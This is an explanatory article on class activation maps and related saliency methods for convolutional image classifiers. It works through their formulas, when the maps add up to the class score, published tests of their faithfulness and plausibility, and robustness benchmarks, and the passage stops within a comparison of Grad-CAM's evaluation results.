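# Do class activation maps explain a network's decisions, and does keeping them consistent make it more robust?

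## How a convolutional network classifies an image, and how its heatmap is made

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows how much each region of an image raised or lowered a neural network's score for one class. Researchers lay it over the image in colour, usually with red for high values and blue for low ones. A CAM is one kind of saliency map, which is any map that rates image regions by their importance to a model's output.

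Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional neural networks. They became the leading design for image recognition after 2012, when a network now known as AlexNet reached an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The runner-up's error rate was 26.1% (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*).

### From pixels to feature maps

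An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across that grid. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The results for one filter at all positions form a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on a million or more labelled photographs.

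Zeiler and Fergus traced strong responses in a trained network back to the pixels that caused them. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, and those in the third to textures such as mesh. In the fourth layer, some responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and in the fifth, to whole objects such as keyboards. One fifth-layer feature map responded to the background grass rather than the objects in front of it, which shows that a late feature map can respond to what surrounds the labelled object.

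If an image shifts, the output of a convolution shifts in the same way. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this property, called equivariance to translation, among the main features of convolutional layers. It is exact for a plain convolution but only approximate for a whole network, because some layers skip positions to shrink the grid and because the image has edges. The approximation is good enough that a late feature map can still show roughly where features are in the image.

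The grid becomes very coarse as the image passes through the network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which many later studies use. ResNet-50 reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to grids of 112, 56, 28 and then 14 positions a side, and finally to 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7.

### From feature maps to a decision

ResNet-50 next replaces each of these feature maps with its average over all 49 positions. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed this step, called global average pooling, to replace the large fully connected layers at the end of earlier networks. Averaging has no weights to train, so it cannot overfit, and it makes the output less sensitive to where an object is in the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the paper's network had a test error of 10.41% with averaging and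 11.59% with a fully connected layer instead. With dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, the fully connected version's error fell to 10.88%. Many modern designs still average just before the final classification, according to *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026).

In the network of Lin and colleagues every class had a feature map of its own. ResNet-50 has more feature maps than classes, and a final layer of weights connects the two. Write $f_k(i)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $i$, $N$ for the number of positions, $w_k^c$ for the weight that links feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ for a constant called the bias. The class score, or logit, is

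$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_i f_k(i) \right).$$

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total over all classes:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

The class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest score, is the network's answer.

### The class activation map and its sum

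Averaging discards the positions, but the feature maps that went into the average still hold them. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, made use of this by applying the final weights to the feature maps before the average instead of after it. The class activation map for class $c$ is

$$M_c(i) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i).$$

Its link to the class score takes one line of algebra. Both the average and the weighted sum are plain additions, so their order does not matter:

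$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i) = b_c + \frac{1}{N} \sum_i M_c(i).$$

The class score equals the mean of the map's values plus the bias. In their formula, Zhou and colleagues summed over positions, where most networks average, and set the bias to zero because it made almost no difference to accuracy, so their score is the sum of the map's values.

For example, a network might have two 2-by-2 feature maps, with weights of 2 and −1 for the class and a bias of zero.

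| Position | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $M_c = 2f_1 - f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Computed the usual way, the class score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. The mean of the map is also (8 + 0 + 0 − 4) / 4 = 1, so the map divides the score exactly among the four positions, which few explanation methods do. The top left corner added 2 to the score, the bottom right subtracted 1, and the other two positions contributed nothing.

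However, the map accounts for only one class score, while the network's decision depends on how the scores compare. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that a class's map can change while every decision stays the same. Suppose we add 3 to the weight on the second feature map for every class in the example. Every class score rises by 3, since that feature map has a mean of 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so no probability changes for any image. Yet the weight for the class in the table is now 2 instead of −1, and its map becomes (8, 0, 0, 8). The bottom right corner, which had counted against the class, now looks like equally strong evidence for it as the top left. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image but have different maps, and we cannot tell from the probabilities alone which map is right.

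### What happens before anyone sees the map

The raw map is a small grid of positive and negative numbers. Several more steps turn it into the picture shown in a paper or on a doctor's screen, and each step removes information.

Most software first sets the map's negative values to zero. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) did this in *Grad-CAM*, which extends the map to other convolutional networks, because they wanted only the features that count in favour of the class. They argued that negative regions probably belong to other classes, and found that maps that kept the negative values sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. Oh and Noh also treat setting negative values to zero as the default. In the example, (8, 0, 0, −4) becomes (8, 0, 0, 0), so a viewer can no longer tell the corner that counted against the class from those that played no part. The map's mean also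 no longer equals the class score, since the mean is now 2 and the score is still 1.

The next step rescales the map to a fixed range, so the strongest point always gets the hottest colour. As a result, the picture doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Maps of (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.08, 0, 0, 0) look the same, although the first contributes a hundred times as much to the class score as the second.

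The normalisation formula also affects the heatmap. Max normalisation divides every value by the largest. Min-max normalisation subtracts the smallest value and then divides by the range. If it is applied before negative values are cut to zero, it turns (8, 0, 0, −4) into (1, 0.33, 0.33, 0), so two corners that contributed nothing appear faintly on the map. If the last value were −40, those two corners would be at 0.83, nearly as bright as the corner that contributed most. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) found that, in practice, one unusually low value can brighten nearly the whole map.

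They measured the effect on a set of bird photographs, scoring how well boxes drawn from the maps overlapped with the correct boxes around the birds. With min-max normalisation, ordinary CAM averaged 61.1 across three networks, ahead of a rival training method, Hide-and-Seek, at 60.6. When they changed only the rescaling, to max normalisation, Hide-and-Seek led by 65.4 to 62.4.

The last step is to enlarge the map to the size of the image. A 7 by 7 map has 49 numbers for an image of 50,176 pixels, so each number covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Software usually fills the gaps by interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. Some methods also blur the map, such as the one in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which applies light Gaussian smoothing before resizing. The smooth contours that a viewer sees around a dog's ear therefore come from the software, because the network's own map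 is too coarse to show them. The pixels responsible for a high value may also lie outside its block, because each late feature depends on a larger patch of the image.

Zhou and colleagues modified their networks to make the heatmaps less coarse. They removed several late layers from GoogLeNet, which raised its map's resolution from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, and added a new convolutional layer before the average. The network's top-5 localisation error (the share of images for which none of five guesses had both the correct class and a correct box) fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but its top-1 classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

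### Other saliency maps

Several methods start from the pixels instead of the last feature maps, and later comparisons use them as alternatives to class activation maps or as checks on them.

- **Pixel gradients.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how much the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and took the size of that change as the pixel's importance.
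- **Guided backpropagation.** Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, altered the gradient calculation so that negative signals drop out on the way back to the image. The pictures are sharper, but the result is no longer a true gradient, as they noted themselves.
- **Integrated gradients.** A plain gradient can be zero for a feature that mattered, if the score has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore added up the gradients along a path from a neutral image, such as a black one, to the real image. The pixel values then sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two.
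- **Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian but left a ball in view, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball".

### Ways to change an image, and how to score the damage

In occlusion, researchers change an image to learn about the network. They also change images to test robustness, by measuring how much accuracy drops. The drop depends on the kind of change, and four kinds appear repeatedly in studies of heatmaps.

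Common corruptions degrade an image in ordinary ways, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. Adversarial perturbations are small changes, often too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a particular network fail. Geometric transformations move, rotate, flip or resize the image. A new domain is a different kind or source of images, such as sketches for a network trained only on photographs, or scans from another hospital.

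*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes corruption robustness from adversarial robustness. Corruption robustness is a network's average accuracy over a range of corruptions chosen without regard to the network, while adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the most damaging change within a small size limit. A network can do well on one and badly on the other. Robustness also varies with the type of geometric change. Zeiler and Fergus found that their network's output was stable when they shifted or scaled an image, but generally not when they rotated it.

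The standard test for common corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the ImageNet validation images. It applies 15 corruptions, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital faults, at five levels of severity each. Researchers are supposed to test on these images and never train on them. Because fog does more harm than a change of brightness, the raw error rates do not compare well, so the benchmark divides them by those of AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ (here a fault, no longer a class) at severity $s$, then its corruption error is

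$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 76.7, with a range from 57 for brightness to 89 for the blur of frosted glass.

A network can get a better mCE simply by being more accurate overall. ResNet-50's error on clean images was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so its relative advantage shrank on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error to measure how much accuracy a network loses to corruption. They found almost no difference between AlexNet and the ResNets on that measure. Papers also differ in what they report. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives the plain average error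 beside the mCE, and notes that research groups have prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways. Small gaps between scores from different papers may therefore mean little.

### The two claims

The first claim at issue is that a class activation map explains why a network chose its answer. The second, made by some researchers, is that a network becomes more robust, or easier to interpret, if training penalizes differences between the map of an image and the map of an altered copy. Their papers often call the heatmap the network's "attention", but this use of the word is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer.

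## When the map adds up to the class score, and when it does not

The original class activation map needs a single weight linking each feature map to each class, and many networks have no such weights. VGG-16, for example, feeds its last feature maps into three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. A feature map's effect on a class therefore passes through thousands of intermediate values. To get a map from VGG-16, researchers had to replace those layers with average pooling and retrain the network, which raised its top-1 error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to avoid this retraining and loss of accuracy.

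### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM uses gradients in place of the missing weights. The gradient of the class score with respect to one number in a feature map is how fast the score would change if that number rose very slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes these gradients for a whole layer in one pass.

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the feature maps $f_k(i)$ of one convolutional layer, usually the last, and the score $S_c$ of the class to explain.
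2. Compute the gradient $g_k(i) = \partial S_c / \partial f_k(i)$ for every feature map $k$ and position $i$.
3. Average each feature map's gradients over its $N$ positions to get its weight, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i g_k(i)$.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and set negative values to zero:

$$G_c(i) = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k f_k(i)\right).$$

None of these steps requires average pooling or even a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied them to networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures.

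If the network does end in average pooling and one linear layer, we can work out the gradients by hand. The class score is then the weighted sum of the feature maps' means plus a bias, so raising $f_k(i)$ slightly raises the score by $w_k^c / N$ times as much, whatever the position. All the gradients of a feature map are equal, so averaging them loses nothing, and $\alpha_k = w_k^c / N$. Grad-CAM therefore gives

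$$G_c(i) = \max\left(0, \frac{M_c(i)}{N}\right),$$

which is the class activation map divided by a constant, without its negative values. The constant disappears when software rescales the map. In the earlier example of two feature maps with weights of 2 and −1, the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and −0.25. Before the cut-off, the map is (2, 0, 0, −1), a quarter of the class activation map (8, 0, 0, −4), and its values add up to the class score of 1.

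ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*). So for ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at the last layer is as exact as the original map, apart from the cut-off.

### Where averaging breaks the link

The trouble starts when the layers after the last feature maps, called the head, treat positions differently. The simplest case is a single fully connected layer that reads the feature maps directly, without averaging them first. It has a separate weight for every position:

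$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k \sum_i w_k^c(i) \, f_k(i).$$

The gradient at position $i$ is now $w_k^c(i)$, which can be large in one corner and zero or negative in another. Grad-CAM replaces these weights with their average.

A network with one feature map, four positions and no bias is enough to show the damage.

| Position | Feature map | Head weight | Contribution to the score | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
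| Top left | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The class score is 8, and all of it comes from the top left. The average head weight is 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map unchanged and peaks at the bottom right, where the head's weight is 0. If the value there rose from 3 to 300, the score would stay at 8, but the rescaled heatmap would show almost nothing except that corner.

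The total is also wrong, at 5 instead of 8. Before the cut-off, the Grad-CAM map's total is less than the score (without the bias) by $N$ times the covariance between head weights and feature values across positions, summed over the feature maps. Here the covariance is 0.75 and $N$ is 4, which gives the missing 3. With average pooling, each feature map has the same head weight at every position, so the covariance is zero.

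### HiResCAM's formula and guarantee

Draelos and Carin's remedy, HiResCAM, is to skip the averaging. It multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient and then adds up over the feature maps:

$$H_c(i) = \sum_k g_k(i) \, f_k(i).$$

In the example this gives (8, 0, 0, 0), which matches the column of contributions. The same is true of any network with one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. The gradient is then the head weight, so $H_c(i)$ is the part of the sum for $S_c$ that comes from position $i$, and the map adds up to $S_c - b_c$. If the network uses average pooling before that layer, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original map are the same apart from a constant factor and the cut-off.

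The guarantee does not hold for earlier layers, or for networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method that offers this guarantee for every architecture. For sensitive uses, they recommended choosing a network that ends in one fully connected layer.

Extra layers in the head can stop the map from adding up to the class score. Suppose a feature map has the values 2 and 2, and a unit in the head adds them, subtracts 3 and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The score is 1. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives (2, 2), which adds up to 4. There is no obvious way to divide the score exactly between the two values, because setting either one to zero would reduce the score to zero.

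The Shapley value is game theory's standard answer to such problems. Players join a game one at a time, and each player's share is the average amount by which its arrival raises the payoff, taken over every possible order. In this example each position gets 0.5. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, treated the positions of the last grid as players and the class score as the payoff. If a straight-line approximation replaces the head, each position adds its feature values times their gradients, whatever the order. HiResCAM's map is thus the exact Shapley division of the approximated score, and it is only as good as the approximation. Grad-CAM's map lacks this property, but Cai suggests that one reason to accept the loss is that gradients can be noisy, while the feature maps reliably keep the layout of the image.

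Draelos and Carin measured the distance between Grad-CAM's maps and the true contributions to the class score on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps on the standard versions. In the ResNet version, Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero by definition, since its map consists of the true contributions.

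They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the labelled object. For sofas, 80% of the answers on focus favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM. In the ResNet version, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped a little better with the outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%). So people preferred the map that departed from the network's calculation. Such departures could mislead a doctor reading chest CT scans. In two examples of lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

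### Other ways to set the weights

Like Grad-CAM, most later methods compute a weighted sum of feature maps. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) distinguishes them by how they calculate the weights.

| Method | Weight of a feature map |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient over all positions |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive gradients only |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with positions counted in proportion to the feature map's values |
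| Score-CAM | Based on the class score for a copy of the image masked by the feature map |
| Ablation-CAM | Fraction of the class score lost on setting the feature map to zero |
| Eigen-CAM | Taken from the first principal component of the feature maps |

All six methods assign a single number to each feature map. In the example above, they can therefore return only a multiple of (2, 0, 0, 3), and no choice of number moves the peak to the top left.

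Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++* to produce better maps of images that contain several objects of the same class. In their hypothetical example, three feature maps of 80 positions each are active at 15, 4 and 2 positions, with a gradient of 1 at each active position. Grad-CAM weights these maps by 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so objects that cover few positions fade from the final map. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and multiplies each positive one by a coefficient derived from second and third derivatives of the score.

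Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found several errors in the derivation of Grad-CAM++. For instance, it solves for a large number of unknown coefficients with only one equation per class. In practice, most of the coefficients hardly vary. For a sample image in VGG-16, most were between 0.48 and 0.53, so they act nearly like a constant factor, which disappears when software rescales the map. A few were unstable, with extremes of about −1.4 million and 559,000 across 10,000 images.

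Lerma and Lucas then multiplied 4,219 images by their heatmaps and fed the results back to the network. The probability of the correct class was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, but only 1.06 times as high as with a version of Grad-CAM whose only change was to drop negative gradients. Most of the gain over Grad-CAM therefore came from dropping negative gradients.

In networks with average pooling, a feature map's gradient has the same sign at every position, so dropping negative gradients removes every feature map that counts against the class. Grad-CAM++ can therefore break the link between the heatmap and the class score even in a ResNet, where plain Grad-CAM preserves it. Lerma and Lucas also found software that drops negative gradients under the name Grad-CAM, so two heatmaps with that label may come from different formulas.

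XGrad-CAM is a useful test of what adding up can prove. Its weight is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_i g_k(i) \, f_k(i)}{\sum_i f_k(i)},$$

and multiplying by the feature map and adding up over positions gives back $\sum_i g_k(i) f_k(i)$, the same total as HiResCAM. In the example the weight is 8/5 = 1.6 and the map is (3.2, 0, 0, 4.8). These values add up to the class score of 8, yet most of the credit still goes to the corner that contributed nothing. A correct total is therefore no proof that the map divides it correctly. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, XGrad-CAM also still depends on how reliable the gradients are in deeper layers.

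Some methods don't use gradients. Score-CAM (2019) enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask, runs the network on what remains visible, and bases the map's weight on the increase in the network's confidence. Ablation-CAM deletes one feature map at a time and bases its weight on the drop in the class score. In a network with average pooling, that drop equals the feature map's classifier weight times its mean, so a strongly active feature map counts twice, once in the drop and once in the map itself. Both methods need a separate run for every feature map, or 2,048 runs per image for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Cai reports that Score-CAM takes over 32 hours on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with that network, while Grad-CAM takes 30 minutes.

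According to *NObSP* (2026), Eigen-CAM takes its weights from the first principal component of the feature maps, which is the pattern that accounts for most of their variation. The calculation doesn't use the class score, so the map is the same for every class. It shows where the feature maps are active, but not which activity supported the answer.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

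Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, took the problem of the single weight to its extreme, a head that ignores part of the image completely. They first proved a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and drew all the other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at every position $i$, including those in the lower half, satisfies

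$$\mathbb{E}[G_c(i)] \ge \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{N'}{16\pi}} \, \frac{\tau^2}{N} \, \lVert m_i \rVert.$$

Here $N$ and $N'$ are the numbers of positions before and after pooling, and $\lVert m_i \rVert$ measures the brightness of the image patch that feeds position $i$. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not black, so on average Grad-CAM highlights whatever is in the unseen half.

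The theorem has two limitations. The expected value is above zero only because the cut-off removes negative values, which random weights with mean zero are as likely to give as positive ones. The theorem also assumes random weights, so it applies only to untrained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this the main limitation, although they cite research in which some networks stay close to their starting weights during training.

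They therefore also trained a realistic network, a modified VGG-16. They removed its last pooling layer, so that the final grid had 14 rows instead of 7, and permanently set to zero all the weights from the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. They traced the connections back to the image and found that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still reached a top-1 accuracy of 66.5% on ImageNet, against 71.5% for the same design with no weights forced to zero.

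For the test, they made two sets of 100 images. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. They made the first set, STACK-MIX, by pasting together strips of two photographs, and the second, STACK-GEN, by using an image generator to produce pictures of one animal on top of another. They then divided the norm of the heatmap in the unseen part (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole heatmap.

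| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Opti-CAM searches for the weights that make the class score highest when the heatmap masks the image. Every method should score zero in the unseen zone. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%, the square root of 54/224, because these percentages are not shares of the map's area or of its total value. Grad-CAM's map was thus much fainter in the unseen zone than elsewhere, while Eigen-CAM's was slightly stronger there than a uniform map would be.

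HiResCAM could hardly fail this test, because the blocked weights are zero, which makes the gradients and the map zero too. But its enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% was invisible to the network. HiResCAM would never have highlighted the 37% in between, even though the network could use it.

The experiment proves that a heatmap can highlight pixels with no influence on the answer, but it depends on a head that can weight positions differently. In a ResNet, average pooling gives every position the same weight, so nobody could block part of the last grid this way without changing the design. The result is most relevant to networks like VGG-16, and to Grad-CAM at earlier layers, where the gradients also vary with position.

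### What an exact map leaves out

HiResCAM's blank area arises because software shows the credit for each position on the last grid only over the block of pixels beneath it, although the position also draws on pixels outside that block. The blocked network used only the top five rows of the grid, which lie over the top 80 rows of pixels. But it could respond to the top 170 rows, because each position in the fifth row draws on pixels as far as 90 rows below its own block. Because such maps are coarse, *NObSP* judges them by region. When it used a pixel-by-pixel measure, every method scored near zero.

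An exact map also sums over the feature maps, so it does not show which features contributed to the score. A value of 8 at one position may come from a single feature that contributed 8, or from one that contributed 10 and another that subtracted 2. Nor does the map show whether those features are stripes, ears or the grass behind the animal. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this limit. Their map located a cat but did not make clear why the network predicted "tiger cat", so they multiplied it by a guided backpropagation image to bring out details such as the stripes.

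Even an exact map still covers only one class score. Cai found a way to bring the other classes in. If Grad-CAM explains the probability $P_c$ instead of the score, then before the cut-off its map is

$$P_c \sum_{j \ne c} P_j \left( G_c(i) - G_j(i) \right),$$

where $G_c$ and $G_j$ are the maps of the individual scores, also before the cut-off. The new map compares the class with each of its rivals and gives more weight to the likelier ones. It also settles the ambiguity that Oh and Noh pointed out. Adding the same amount to every class's weight on a feature map changes all the individual maps equally, so their differences stay the same.

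However, the map fades as the network becomes more certain. When ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability within $10^{-15}$ of 1, the map no longer highlighted the animal. Cai therefore explained the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability. This keeps the map visible, but including the class score brings back some of the ambiguity.

### Building the map into the network

*Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) changes the network so that the map is a step in calculating the class score, rather than proposing a better formula for existing networks. It replaces the average pooling and fully connected layers with a convolution that processes one position at a time and outputs one map per class. Each class score is then, by construction, the mean of that class's map.

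This changes little for ResNet-50. The order of weighting and averaging does not affect the score, so the new network can compute exactly the same functions as the old one, and its map is the original class activation map. The benefit is greater for VGG-16. Its fully connected layers become convolutions that process each position separately, so the map is exact even though several layers follow the last feature maps. But the head can now combine evidence from different positions only by averaging it.

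*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) uses a related design that assigns a group of the last feature maps to each class. The average of each group equals the Grad-CAM map for its class, so the maps for all classes can be computed without gradients.

Building the map into the network also lets researchers control it during training. Djoumessi and Berens added a penalty on the absolute values in the maps, which makes the maps sparse by pushing weak values to zero. They tested the networks on photographs and OCT scans of the retina, and on chest X-rays. Accuracy changed little. ResNet-50 scored 89.9% on the photographs with or without the built-in map, and 89.5% with the penalty. Its largest loss was on the X-rays, where accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.2% with the built-in map, and to 94.1% with the penalty.

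One test of whether the maps found signs of disease was how many of the 15 most highlighted patches overlapped with clinicians' marks. On the OCT scans with ResNet-50, the share was 15% for Grad-CAM, 46% for Soft-CAM and 86% for Soft-CAM with the penalty. The new formula cannot explain the gap between Grad-CAM and Soft-CAM, because both compute the same kind of map for a ResNet. More likely causes are that the two networks were trained separately and that software processed their maps differently. The further increase with the penalty suggests that much of the benefit comes from the penalty, which changes what the network learns.

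They also covered the highlighted patches one after another and recorded how the network's confidence fell. A lower average means the patches mattered more. On the OCT scans, the penalised ResNet-50 did best of the seven methods, at 0.57 against 0.84 for Grad-CAM. On the retinal photographs, the two Soft-CAM versions came last, at 0.79 and 0.78, behind Grad-CAM at 0.75 and guided backpropagation at 0.69. The comparison is imperfect because the Soft-CAM scores come from different networks than the rest. But a map can be exact on the last grid and still do poorly when parts of the image are covered. Soft-CAM's grid has only 16 by 16 positions for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and each position draws on a wide area of the image. Djoumessi and Berens name the coarse grid and these wide areas as the method's main limitation.

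## What a heatmap must do to count as an explanation

A map can divide the class score exactly and still do badly when researchers cover parts of the image, as Soft-CAM did on retinal photographs. Whether that counts against the map depends on what we want from it. Papers on heatmaps ask for at least four different things:

- The map's values add up to the class score, apart from a constant.
- The map predicts changes, so that altering a region with a high value alters the output a lot.
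- The map singles out one class, so that the map for "dog" shows evidence for the dog and not for the cat beside it.
- The map matches human judgement about which region is relevant.

The first three demands concern faithfulness, or how well a map shows what the model's output depends on. The last concerns plausibility, or how closely a map matches the region a person considers relevant. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, calls evaluation a persistent source of disagreement. One reason is that a map can meet any of these demands and fail another.

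### Cases where the demands conflict

Suppose a network outputs 1 if it finds at least one dog and 0 otherwise, and a photograph shows two dogs. Covering either dog alone leaves the output at 1, so a map that shows the effect of covering one region must give each dog 0. A map whose values sum to the output must give the two dogs a total of 1, so no map can meet both requirements. The Shapley value gives each dog 0.5, which divides the credit fairly but overstates the effect of covering either one.

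Something similar can happen in a ResNet, even though its class activation map is exact. Suppose each of two dogs adds 10 to the class score, and the only rival class has a score of 0. Covering one dog halves the score, from 20 to 10, but the probability only falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.99995. The map correctly shows how much each dog adds to the score, but it is a poor guide to the probability, which most tests of heatmaps record.

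Singling out a class is another, separate requirement. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, compared maps for a photograph of a dog and a cat, to which VGG-16 gave probabilities of 97.12% and 0.68%. Grad-CAM separated the two classes better than Score-CAM. Score-CAM's weights depend on changes in the network's confidence, and a probability below 1% leaves little room for change. Yet Li and colleagues considered Score-CAM more faithful for images with several objects, because its maps covered more of them. That coverage is judged against what is in the picture, so it bears on faithfulness only if the network used all those objects.

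The difference between a plausible map and a faithful one is clearest when a network has learned a shortcut. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will classify images by the cross. A map that highlights the cross is faithful, but a user who expects to see the tumour will call it a bad map. The same user would accept a map that outlines the tumour, even though it would misrepresent how the network classifies the images.

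Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, a retrained network reached 90%. The maps were valuable because they differed from what a person would hope to see. However, they only suggested the cause, which the count of men and women and the retraining then supported.

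### How Grad-CAM's inventors tested it

Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated Grad-CAM with two human studies and one test of faithfulness. In the first study, 43 online workers saw visualisations of photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and chose which of the two each visualisation depicted. The study used 90 image-class pairs, four kinds of visualisation and nine ratings for each. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmap by a guided backpropagation image, and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone.

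The workers chose between only two classes, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. They scored 11 points above that with Guided Grad-CAM and slightly below it with guided backpropagation. The study did not test the plain heatmap. All four visualisations were detailed pixel images, with or without Grad-CAM as a mask.

The second study showed 54 workers visualisations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, for images that both networks had classified correctly, and asked which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The workers favoured VGG-16 by an average of 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. But they could not check whether a picture showed what the network had used, so their answers are evidence of how plausible the pictures looked.

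To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering the image patch by patch. They averaged the rank correlation between the two kinds of map over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the regions in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Map | Rank correlation with occlusion |
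|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP (passes the score back through the layers as probabilities) | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

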